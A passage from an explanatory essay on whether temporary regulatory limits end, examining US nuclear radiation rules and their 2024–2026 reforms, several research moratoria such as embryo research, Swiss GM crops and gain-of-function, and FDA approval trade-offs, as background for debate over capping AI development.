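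A common estimate is that a radiation dose of 10 rem gives one person in a hundred a cancer they would not otherwise have had. Under the model, the risk at lower doses is calculated by reducing that figure in proportion to the dose. Checking the result is much harder. David Brenner, who directs a radiation research centre at Columbia University, explains in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that about 40% of Americans develop cancer anyway, so researchers are looking for a tiny increase on top of a very large number. The table below shows how many people a study would need in each of two groups, one exposed and one not, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase in cancer by the usual statistical standard.

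| Dose | Extra cancer risk if the model is right | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rem | 1 in 100 | 38,000 |
| 5 rem (a worker's yearly limit) | 1 in 200 | 150,000 |
| 0.1 rem (the public's yearly limit) | 1 in 10,000 | 376 million |

At the public limit, each group would have to be larger than the US population. Laboratory work and pooling many studies can help somewhat, but researchers can't directly test the model at the doses that matter most to people living near a plant.

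Both sides of the argument therefore tend to claim too much. Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026) cites an Idaho National Laboratory report in which researchers found that studies had generally not shown statistically significant harm below 10 rem when people received the dose slowly. That is true, but a study that is too small would find no significant harm even if the model were exactly right. People who defend the model at very low doses are extending a line beyond the data to predict harm that nobody has observed, though they may be right to do so as a precaution.

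No practical trial would settle whether low doses of radiation are harmless, so a cap that stayed in place until someone proved they were would never end, even if no official blocked the research. In the earlier account of missing evidence, an official blocked a trial that would have settled the question.

### Why "as low as reasonably achievable" has no natural end

If every dose of radiation carries some risk, reducing exposure makes people safer even when it is already below the legal limit. For about fifty years the NRC has therefore required nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep doses as far below the limit as they reasonably can, a rule known as ALARA, for "as low as reasonably achievable".

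How far that is depends on what "reasonably" means. Imagine a plant whose workers together receive 100 person-rem a year, for example, 100 people receiving one rem each. Its managers can add layers of shielding, each of which halves the remaining dose and costs twice as much as the one before. Suppose everyone agrees that avoiding one person-rem is worth $5,000.

| Shielding | Dose avoided each year | Yearly cost | Cost per person-rem avoided | Reasonable? |
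|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 50 person-rem | $50,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Second layer | 25 person-rem | $100,000 | $4,000 | Yes |
| Third layer | 12.5 person-rem | $200,000 | $16,000 | No |

The managers stop after two layers, so in theory ALARA has a stopping point, but that point can move. If a new material cuts the cost of the third layer to $50,000, that layer costs $4,000 per person-rem and becomes reasonable. Better technology would normally make a plant cheaper, but here it makes the plant safer instead. The stopping point also depends on the $5,000 figure. The NRC publishes a figure like this for its own analyses, but ALARA itself is a duty to be reasonable, and people disagree about what that means. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Texas Public Radio that the principle was a fair idea but in practice pushed companies into ever stricter measures. The NRC's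 chairman, Ho Nieh, compares it to a road with a 55 mph limit and a second rule that drivers must go as slowly as is reasonably achievable.

Under a threshold model, by contrast, further shielding would be worth nothing once everyone's dose was below the level at which radiation becomes harmful. Managers would stop adding it without anyone having to define "reasonable".

This is one source of what critics call a regulatory ratchet, in which regulators add safety requirements more easily than they remove them. When shielding gets cheaper, plants have to install more of it, but nobody has to take any out if shielding later becomes more expensive or research shows that the risk is lower than people thought. An inspector who proposed removing some would take responsibility for a small amount of extra radiation, while the savings would go to the plant's owner.

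Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, argues that ALARA gives companies an incentive to keep up practices that protect workers and the public. If the linear model is right, keeping doses well below the limits prevents some cancers, though too few to identify. Opponents sometimes write as if ALARA achieved nothing, but their complaint should be that nobody checks whether the last improvements were worth their cost.

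### What made American reactors expensive

Safety rules that keep tightening would matter most if they explained why new reactors became unaffordable. The evidence for that is surprisingly thin.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all the reactors ever built. Costs rose quickly in the United States but much more slowly in many other countries, and in some places and periods they fell. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. If that is right, something about the United States drove its costs up. In *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, a Breakthrough Institute article about the paper, Nordhaus points to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, and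 delays and costs at those plants rose sharply. But the comparison between countries can't show how much of the increase came from safety rules, because American reactors also had different owners, builders and designs.

The paper drew sharp replies. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accuse it of using data selectively, for example by ignoring problems with the French figures. They also object to its use of overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built overnight and no interest were due. Leaving out interest hides much of what a delay costs. In the invented example below, a plant has an overnight cost of $4 billion, which the owner borrows in equal amounts over the years of construction.

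| Interest rate | Built in 5 years | Built in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4.4 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 8% | $4.9 billion | $6.6 billion |
| 14% | $5.6 billion | $9.7 billion |

All six plants cost the same on the overnight measure. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to know what utilities actually paid. It matters less for the claim that the United States was unusual, because delays there were severe and including interest would make American costs look worse. The complaint about French data matters more, because France is the best-known example of a country that built many reactors without costs growing as they did in the United States.

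*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examines American costs instead of comparing countries. According to MIT News, the study found that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one, although builders normally expect repetition to save money. It also found that changes in safety regulation could explain some of the extra cost but were only one of numerous factors. The Institute for Progress, which works on policies to speed up innovation, highlights the study's finding that 72% of the increase for plants built between 1976 and 1988 came from indirect costs, which pay for people such as engineers and managers rather than for the plant itself. Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated that the amount of material in a plant also grew, but by only 25% to 50%, between the early 1970s and 1980.

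The 72% figure for indirect costs doesn't show whether regulation was to blame, though some readers take it as proof that it was and others as proof that it wasn't. A company might hire more engineers to document compliance with new rules or to sort out a badly planned building site, and both would count as indirect costs. So the study doesn't establish precisely how much of the rise safety rules caused, or that regulation caused most of it.

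One way regulation raised indirect costs was by changing during construction. The Cato Institute, which usually argues for less regulation, describes how builders had to redo work to meet new requirements. Introducing a strict rule halfway through a project adds the costs of demolition, redesign, idle workers and extra interest, which builders would avoid if regulators announced the same rule before work began. Changes to the rules may therefore have cost more than their strictness. Cato also acknowledges that some of the new rules came from experience. In 1975, for example, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned a room full of cables, and regulators had good reason to respond.

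Other causes had nothing to do with safety. Before the 1973 oil crisis, American electricity demand grew by about 7% a year, so a utility could expect it to nearly double in the ten years it might take to plan and build a reactor. Growth then fell to 2% or 3% a year, or only about 28% over ten years, and many planned reactors were no longer needed. Utilities placed their last reactor orders for decades in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island. Interest rates rose to very high levels around 1980, with the effect shown in the table. Some projects were also badly run. Builders who had managed coal plants took on much more complicated work, often before the designs were finished.

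These causes made each other worse. A new rule delays a plant, high interest makes the delay expensive, and weak demand gives the owner a reason to slow down or cancel. It is therefore doubtful that anyone could assign each cause a percentage of the blame, even with perfect accounts. The safest conclusion is that tightening rules contributed substantially to the American decline but would probably not have caused it alone. Nuclear power is a good example of a ratchet, but it does not show that a ratchet can kill an industry by itself.

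### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

For a long time nobody in Washington made much effort to loosen the rules, but in 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities from both parties. Congress directed the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently and not unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. It also reduced fees for companies developing new kinds of reactor. Congress was trying to give the agency a reason to consider forgone benefits as well as accidents.

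President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which required a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations and set deadlines for the agency's decisions. The order also directed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider fixed radiation limits instead.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA but keep the radiation model. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the agency found too little scientific evidence for a level below which radiation is safe, as it had in a review between 2015 and 2021. The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which plants must do more to protect workers as doses get closer to the limits. McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) adds that the maximum doses would stay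 the same and that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. The new rule could take effect in early 2027.

People disagree about whether the change is large. Lyman told Reuters that it would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money (*US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, The Daily Record, 2026). Reason complains that the NRC has merely deleted a word, and cites the agency's estimate that the revisions would save the industry $9.53 million a year. Spread across the roughly 94 reactors in operation, that is about $100,000 each, a trivial sum for a nuclear plant. If the estimate is right, then either ALARA was never a major cost for existing plants or the new rule keeps most of it under another name. Nieh expects little to change at existing plants. He thinks the benefit will go to companies designing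 new reactors, which will know in advance how much shielding they need, though nobody can check this until someone builds one.

The NRC has also adopted final rules that change its procedures. On 22 October 2026 it began allowing companies to support their applications with tests and analyses from reactor demonstrations run by the Energy Department or the military. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the agency says it will still review each design independently, which critics doubt. A week later the agency set time limits for contested hearings, in which members of the public can challenge a licence. These hearings often took years, but they will have to finish within 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on how complicated the case is, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*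 (2026). The limits apply from 3 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). A broader overhaul of licensing and oversight, reported in Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, is still a proposal.

The reforms are evidence against the idea that a ratchet is permanent, since regulators are removing requirements after previously only adding them. But the pressure came from outside the agency. The NRC had reviewed its radiation model a few years earlier and left ALARA in place. It acted after the president ordered it to, when AI data centres were pushing up demand for electricity. Fernandez and Rodrik saw something similar in trade policy, where large reforms tended to come only after a crisis or a change of regime. If ratchets normally loosen this way, the timing depends on outside events and has little to do with when the rule stopped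 being useful.

The reforms also might not last. A later president could order the NRC to bring ALARA back, and companies that take ten years to build a reactor have to consider that possibility before they begin. The agency is also losing experienced staff, and the White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more jobs. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". A regulator with fewer experts might approve reactors faster for a while, but it would also be more likely to miss a safety problem, and Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island suggest that new requirements would quickly follow an accident.

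## Research moratoria: those renewed for decades and those that were lifted

Nuclear plants take years to build and cost billions, so many things besides the law can stop them. A laboratory can often restart within months once it has permission and money, so research moratoria are a clearer test of whether temporary limits end. The US government's refusal to fund research on human embryos and Switzerland's ban on growing genetically modified crops have both lasted for decades. Three moratoria that began in the United States ended within five years: a pause on some gene-splicing experiments, a ban on funding transplants of fetal tissue, and a pause on funding experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. Broader restrictions on fetal tissue and dangerous viruses have since been introduced.

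### Embryo research in the United States

In 1975 the US health department adopted rules on research into in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. According to the Guttmacher Institute, the department would fund such research only if an Ethics Advisory Board had approved the application. The board first met in 1978, and its report *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) accepted the research in principle. The report, as quoted by the National Academies, held that an embryo is "entitled to profound respect" but not necessarily to all the rights of a person. Nobody presented the rules as a ban, but the government disbanded the board in 1980, before it had approved any applications.

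The rules still required the board's approval even though the board no longer existed, so nobody could get federal money for this research. Pierre Soupart, a scientist at Vanderbilt University who had applied in 1977 to study fertilised eggs, died in 1981 without receiving any. *Past Commissions*, an archived history of federal ethics bodies, describes a 15-year moratorium that began when the board ended. The Los Angeles Times (1994) called it a 20-year moratorium, presumably counting from the mid-1970s.

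Any health secretary could have appointed a new board. But the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed abortion, with support from groups that thought an embryo had much the same right to protection as a child, according to Hoke's *New Funds Possible For Embryo Research*. Leaving the board's seats empty had the same effect as a ban on embryo research, so opponents didn't need to pass one. In the 1980s Congress created its own ethics board, made up of twelve of its members, who were also divided over abortion. Hostetler's *Split on Abortion Delays Bioethics Panel* describes how they failed to agree on the last two members of an advisory committee, which delayed its report on fetal research.

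Congress dropped the requirement for a board in 1993, and the following year a panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, recommended paying for some embryo research. Before NIH funded any, Republicans won control of Congress. Two of them, Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, added what became known as the Dickey-Wicker amendment to the budget for 1996. It forbids the health department to pay for creating human embryos for research, or for research that destroys them. The amendment expires with each year's budget, but Congress has renewed it every year since. ERLC's *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), a guide by a Southern Baptist group that supports the amendment, lists it in both the House and Senate bills for 2026. The president signed the final spending act on 3 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

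Congress renews this ban every year through a few lines in an act that funds most of the health department and all of the Education Department. Members who dislike the ban would have to hold up that money, or at least bargain for the ban's removal. The yearly vote is therefore little evidence of how many members would support the ban by itself, and weaker evidence than a yearly vote would normally be that the ban isn't entrenched.

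Officials have instead narrowed the ban by interpretation. Scientists first grew human embryonic stem cells in 1998, using private money, and the department's lawyers concluded the next year that the amendment did not forbid research on cells that others had already taken from an embryo. President Bush limited federal funding for such research to existing cell lines in 2001, President Obama removed the limit in 2009, and a federal appeals court accepted the lawyers' reading in 2011. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, NIH stopped considering new cell lines in January 2026, but scientists can still use federal money to study the lines it approved earlier.

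The ban on federal money never stopped the research. IVF clinics paid for their own work, and embryo researchers mostly follow an unofficial limit of 14 days' development that dates from the 1979 board, according to the Baker Institute's *Politics and Policies Guiding Human Embryo Research in the United States* (2022). There seems to be no estimate of the births or treatments lost. The closest evidence is on the Bush limits. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared stem cell research inside and outside the United States, and found that the American output of papers fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, thanks largely to elite universities and to scientists with foreign partners.

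### Switzerland's five-year ban on modified crops

In November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially, with 55.6% in favour, according to Times Higher Education (2005). The moratorium has never applied to field trials or to selling modified food and animal feed (Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety, *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*). Supporters argued that it would give scientists time to produce the missing evidence, so the government set up National Research Programme 59 (NRP 59) within weeks of the vote. The government later proposed extending the moratorium by three years so that the programme could finish (Swiss government, *GMO-free agriculture*).

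The programme's scientists ran about 30 projects, including outdoor trials of mildew-resistant wheat, and reviewed more than 1,000 published studies. In 2012 they reported finding no harm to health or the environment from genetic modification itself. Farmers could grow modified and conventional crops in the same country, at modest extra cost, if they kept them apart. But the varieties then on the market would have done little for Swiss farmers' incomes.

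Parliament extended the moratorium again within a year, and then three more times.

| New end date | What supporters of the extension wanted to finish first |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | NRP 59 |
| End of 2017 | Wider plans for farm policy |
| End of 2021 | Rules for keeping the two kinds of crop apart |
| End of 2025 | The same rules, and a decision on gene editing |
| End of 2030 | A separate law on new breeding techniques |

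The programme had answered the question of safety, but by then members of parliament were more concerned with the GM-free reputation of Swiss farming and with consumers' ability to avoid modified food. Hardly anyone was asking to grow the crops. The government said it would draft rules for growing them if consumers became more accepting and farmers showed real interest, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*. In 2016 the government proposed rules confining modified crops to particular zones, which would have made it possible to end the moratorium. Parliament rejected the rules and extended the moratorium.

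In 2022 parliament gave the government until the middle of 2024 to propose a way to allow gene editing, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament paves way for genome editing*. Gene editing can change a plant's genes without adding any from another species. The law was not ready in time, and the government warned of a legal vacuum if the moratorium ran out first. A parliamentary committee had suggested extending the moratorium only to the end of 2027, but the government asked for five years. The lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. Nobody in the upper house voted against the extension. The moratorium, which voters adopted for five years, will therefore last at least 25 years.

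The Swiss moratorium is a difficult case for any definition of entrenchment. It stayed in force after its original reason lapsed, when the scientists reported, but the Swiss would almost certainly adopt it again. VLOG's *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering* cites a survey from around the time of the fourth extension in which 79% supported extending it. The survey came from a website financed by Syngenta and Bayer, which sell modified seeds and would have preferred a different answer. Swiss democracy seems to be working as it should, even though the argument voters heard in 2005 was wrong about what would end the moratorium.

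The case also weakens the argument about missing evidence. The moratorium allowed trials and the government paid for them, but the resulting evidence, though favourable, made no difference to the vote. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues calculated in 2011 that every franc spent on research in the wheat trials required another 78 centimes for security, largely because of vandals. No one seems to have estimated the total cost of the moratorium, but NRP 59's findings suggest that its early years cost farmers little. That could change if gene editing produces crops that Swiss farmers want.

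### Recombinant DNA: a pause that the researchers called

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 eleven prominent scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: those that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and those that gave them DNA from animal viruses. They set no end date but called for an international meeting early the next year.

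About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with a scale of precautions, in which riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They also agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. NIH made this scale a binding condition of its grants in June 1976. The full pause had lasted seven months, and the process from the start of the pause to the NIH rules took just under two years.

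At first the precautions were strict, but NIH relaxed them as evidence came in. In one set of experiments, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice were much less likely to catch the virus this way than from the virus itself. By the early 1980s NIH had exempted most recombinant DNA work from the stricter rules. A graded system made this possible by letting scientists do the safer experiments first and use the results to argue for the next step.

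The NIH guidelines are still in force half a century later. In August 2026 the agency published a draft replacement, *Request for Comment* (2026), which would extend oversight to all biological hazards while removing red tape for low-risk research. The pause was short, but it led to a permanent system of oversight. Nobody appears to have quantified the benefits that the pause delayed. Genentech made human insulin in bacteria in 1978 and American patients could buy it from 1982, so a delay of a few months to a year is plausible. But scientists might have faced harsher laws if they had not acted first.

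### Fetal tissue transplants

In 1987 NIH scientists asked permission to transplant tissue from aborted fetuses into the brain of a patient with Parkinson's disease, hoping it would replace cells the disease had killed. The health department refused in March 1988 and suspended federal funding for all such transplants until an expert panel had considered the ethics. A large majority of the panel found the research acceptable if doctors kept it separate from a woman's decision to have an abortion.

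This seemed to be the exit condition, but the panel could only advise. In November 1989 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, extended the moratorium indefinitely because he thought the research would encourage abortions. Congress voted to end it in 1992, but President Bush vetoed the bill. Bill Clinton defeated Bush in that year's election and lifted the moratorium on 22 January 1993, two days after taking office and almost five years after it began.

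This is the only one of the five cases in which later trials allow a reasonable guess at the benefits lost. Once federal money was available, NIH paid for two trials in which some Parkinson's patients received fetal cells and others had sham surgery. The trials reported in 2001 and 2003, and neither met its main goal. Some patients also developed uncontrollable movements that continued even when they reduced their medication. The moratorium therefore probably delayed a disappointing result more than it delayed a treatment, though the surgeons' experience helped researchers who now transplant cells grown from stem cells. People who estimate the benefits lost to a cap tend to assume that the blocked research would have succeeded, which would have been wrong in this case.

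Restrictions on fetal tissue later returned and now cover much more than transplants. In 2019, the first Trump administration ended research with fetal tissue in NIH's own laboratories, and the government denied most outside requests for funding. President Biden reversed this in 2021, but NIH revived the restrictions in 2026 (HealthDay, *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue*). The new policy forbids NIH funding for any research that uses tissue from elective abortions. NIH (2026) says that it funded only 77 such projects in fiscal 2024 and that scientists can use alternatives, such as lab-grown miniature organs.

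### Gain-of-function research, stopped twice

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The controversial kind makes a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread, so that scientists can recognise a threat before it appears in nature. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers responded in January 2012 by voluntarily pausing this work. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year.

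The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories involving anthrax and other pathogens. It stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government had consulted widely and adopted a new policy. The government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, and an advisory board made recommendations in 2016. In December 2017 the health department introduced a system for reviewing risky proposals one by one, and NIH lifted the pause. By then NIH had allowed 10 of the 21 halted projects to continue as exceptions.

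The condition for ending the 2014 pause was much easier to meet than California's condition for new reactors, because the government that imposed the pause could meet it alone. Officials had to write a policy but did not have to prove that the research was safe. Many scientists still think some of it isn't.

The argument continued after the pause was lifted, and it grew much angrier after Covid-19 and the dispute over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. A stricter review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. His order also suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The office missed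 the September deadline. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, as saying there was no practical reason for the delay.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and divides the research into two categories.

- Dangerous gain-of-function research can't receive federal money at all. The definition covers any biological agent, where the 2014 pause named three kinds of virus. It includes making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, if this could seriously damage society.
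- Potentially dangerous research can receive money if an independent review body recommends it and the scientists change their experiments to stay out of the forbidden category.

Projects that NIH flagged in 2025 are still paused. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end once agencies have published guidance and set up the review body. The policy gives agencies 90 days to set up the review body, but allows 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the guidance was due on either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. A Harvard Medical School list that includes notices up to 16 November still described the projects as paused.

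When this suspension ends, only the projects that pass review can resume. The ban on the dangerous category has no end date. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years, but the ban stays in force unless the office changes the policy. Privately funded research remains legal, though officials are considering how to restrict it too. Scientists who break the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years, which may lead cautious universities to avoid even permitted experiments.

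The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that shutting down these broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM did not quantify this loss, which would be hard to do. An estimate would require knowing how often such experiments lead to better vaccines and how often they might start an epidemic, and experts disagree widely about both.

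### What might explain the difference

| Moratorium | Main objection | Who could restart the work | Researchers' view | Work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo research | Moral | Health secretary, later Congress | Mostly against | Private clinics, other countries |
| Swiss crops | Mixed | Parliament | Mostly against | Foreign farms, imports |
| Recombinant DNA | Hazard | Scientists, then NIH | Proposed it | Little, since foreign laboratories joined |
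| Fetal tissue transplants | Moral | Health secretary or president | Mostly against | Private money, Sweden |
| Gain of function, 2014 | Hazard | White House and health department | Divided | Some foreign laboratories |

A moratorium is probably easier to end when it rests on a hazard than on a moral objection, but only if people can study the hazard at low risk. Scientists could study recombinant DNA in weakened bacteria, and people stopped worrying as the experiments found no harm. The gain-of-function dispute also concerned a hazard, but nobody could measure it safely, since the relevant experiment would be to run risky laboratories and count the epidemics. Moral objections to embryo research are as strong now as in 1980, and no experiment could remove them, because scientists can't measure whether an embryo has rights. The fetal tissue moratorium also rested on a moral objection, but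 it ended when a president who did not share the objection took office.

It also helps to have a body with the power to restart the work, but naming one in the rules isn't enough. The 1975 rules named an ethics board, and the government stopped all funding by letting the board disappear. The fetal tissue panel did its job but was powerless when the secretary ignored it. Like the 1975 rules, the 2026 gain-of-function policy depends on a review body that agencies still had to create, although this time there is a deadline. A safer design would specify what happens if the body doesn't exist or doesn't respond.

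The type of authority may matter more. A single agency or president could lift each of the three moratoria that ended, while lifting the restrictions on Swiss crops has always depended on a legislature, as has lifting those on American embryo research since 1996. The exception is embryo research between 1980 and 1993, when a health secretary could have revived the board and none did. However, a president who can lift a restriction alone can also reimpose it alone. Federal policy on fetal tissue changed direction in 1988, 1993, 2019, 2021 and 2026. A scientist planning a ten-year project might well prefer a permanent restriction to repeated reversals.

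Researchers' support doesn't explain much about which moratoria ended. Researchers called the recombinant DNA pause themselves and could end it with their reputations intact, but most opposed both the fetal tissue moratorium and the embryo ban, and only the fetal tissue moratorium ended. The effect of alternatives elsewhere is also unclear. They make a moratorium easier to live with, so fewer people fight it. Swiss consumers, for example, can import whatever their farmers don't grow. Yet surgeons in Sweden and privately funded Americans were transplanting fetal tissue throughout the American moratorium, and it ended within five years.

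Five cases are too few to choose between these explanations. An irrelevant explanation with a 50% chance of fitting each case would still fit all five one time in 32. Historians can easily think of ten such explanations, and somebody who tried all ten would have about a 27% chance of finding at least one that fitted every case.

The two longest moratoria in the group were the two with expiry dates. The restrictions in Swiss law and the American budget would lapse unless legislators renewed them, and legislators always did. An expiry date can't guarantee that a moratorium will end, though expiry dates may have ended others that have since been forgotten.

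### Why famous cases can't give a base rate

Two of the five moratoria lasted for decades, but that 40% is not a reliable estimate of how many moratoria last that long. People discuss these five because they are famous, and fame depends on how a moratorium turned out.

In a hypothetical history, governments and scientists adopt 100 research moratoria. Eighty end within a few years and 20 last for decades. Later writers remember 90% of the long ones, because people are still arguing about them, but only 10% of the short ones. Their examples therefore include 18 long moratoria and 8 short ones. A reader relying on these examples would think that 69% of moratoria last for decades, when the true figure is 20%.

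There must be many short moratoria that few people remember. In July 1976, for instance, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT for three months. It extended the ban once, asked a panel of ordinary residents to study the question, and let the work go ahead under local rules in February 1977. Asilomar, by contrast, is famous because it was short and scientists are proud of it. Both sides of the debate over a pause can cite an accurate example, with supporters choosing Asilomar and opponents Dickey-Wicker.

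Counting the moratoria in force today would not solve the problem, because long moratoria are in force for more years and so are more likely to be counted. Suppose legislators adopt ten moratoria a year, eight lasting two years and two lasting thirty. After thirty years, 16 short ones and 60 long ones would be in force at any time. Long moratoria would then make up 79% of those in force but only 20% of those adopted.

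Whether a moratorium counts as lifted can also depend on the date of the assessment. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* lists the 2014 gain-of-function pause among those quickly lifted. That was correct in 2023, but a broader suspension replaced the pause less than two years later.

A proper sample would start from the day each moratorium was adopted. Researchers could search laws, government gazettes and funding agencies' notices in several countries for every suspension of research presented as temporary. They should record the planned length, the exit condition and who could end it before they look up what happened, so that the outcome doesn't influence how they describe the case. They would then record how long each one lasted, counting those still running as unfinished instead of guessing their final length. They would also need a rule for restrictions that come back, and would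 have to judge separately whether the original reason still held.

If 20% of moratoria were long, researchers would need about 250 cases to estimate that share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Testing whether an exit condition or an expiry date makes a difference would take more cases for the same precision, because researchers would have to divide the sample into groups. The best evidence would come from comparing proposals that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed, as in Freitas-Groff's study of referendums.

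Even this search would miss some important cases. In 1980, the American government disbanded a board rather than announcing a moratorium on embryo research, so the case would not appear on any list of official suspensions.

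## Drug approval: why regulators fear one kind of error more

In the United States, no company may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. This rule was never presented as temporary, but it is relevant to AI because a cap that ends only when somebody shows that stronger systems are safe would need a similar gatekeeper. Economists have also studied the FDA for half a century, so there are estimates of both the harm its caution causes and the harm it prevents.

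### Blame for harm and blame for delay

An FDA reviewer can make two kinds of error. A wrongful approval, or Type I error, is approving a drug that harms people or does nothing for them. A wrongful refusal, or Type II error, is refusing a drug that would have helped, or taking so long over it that patients die waiting. With a fixed amount of evidence, a reviewer can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. More evidence reduces both, but collecting it takes years, and patients wait in the meantime.

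A wrongful approval usually has identifiable victims. When a patient falls ill after taking a pill, the patient's doctor, family and perhaps lawyer suspect the pill. The victims of a wrongful refusal die of their disease, and their death certificates don't mention the drug they never received. Even if a later trial proves that the drug saves one patient in ten, nobody can tell which of the dead it would have saved. Congress holds hearings about drugs that hurt people, but it seldom holds them about drugs that were approved late.

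The official in the earlier example of missing evidence refused to permit a worthwhile trial because they expected more blame than credit. A drug reviewer with the same worry asks for more trials than patients would want.

### An official who counts one error ten times

Suppose companies bring 100 new drugs to a regulator, half of them good and half harmful. A good drug would save 1,000 lives over the ten years before something better replaces it. A harmful one would kill 1,000 people before doctors stopped prescribing it. Good drugs pass a trial 80% of the time and harmful ones 20% of the time. The regulator can approve every drug that passes one trial or require a second, which takes two more years, a fifth of a good drug's useful life.

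| | Approve after one successful trial | Approve after two |
|---|---|---|
| Good drugs approved | 40 | 32 |
| Harmful drugs approved | 10 | 2 |
| Lives saved by good drugs | 40,000 | 25,600 |
| Lives lost to harmful drugs | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Net result if every life counts equally | **+30,000** | **+23,600** |
| Net result if lives lost to harmful drugs count ten times | **−60,000** | **+5,600** |

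Patients who count every life equally would want only one trial. A second trial keeps eight harmful drugs off the market, which saves 8,000 lives, but eight good drugs fail it by bad luck, which loses 8,000. These effects cancel out, but the second trial also delays the other 32 good drugs by two years, and 6,400 people die as a result. An official who counts deaths from approved drugs ten times as heavily sees approval after one trial as a disaster and insists on two. This official wants to be over 90% sure that a drug is good, while patients would accept anything over 50%.

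A much smaller bias would have the same effect, because the official prefers two trials at any weight above 1.8. Above 12.8, even two successful trials would not be enough for approval.

Counting the errors unequally may be reasonable. Many people think it is worse for a regulator to let a company poison someone than to delay a cure. But officials who hold that view should say so openly, since the patients harmed by the delay may disagree.

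### New drugs after the 1962 amendments

Before 1962, an American company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to refuse it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on expensive drugs of doubtful value, but his bill probably would not have passed without the scandal over thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, most of them in Europe. The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug worked, removed the time limit on the FDA's decision and gave the agency control over how companies tested drugs on people.

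Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the effect of the 1962 amendments. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new chemical formula each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall came from the amendments, he modeled drug introductions from 1948 to 1962 using the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 without the amendments, so he attributed the whole decline to them.

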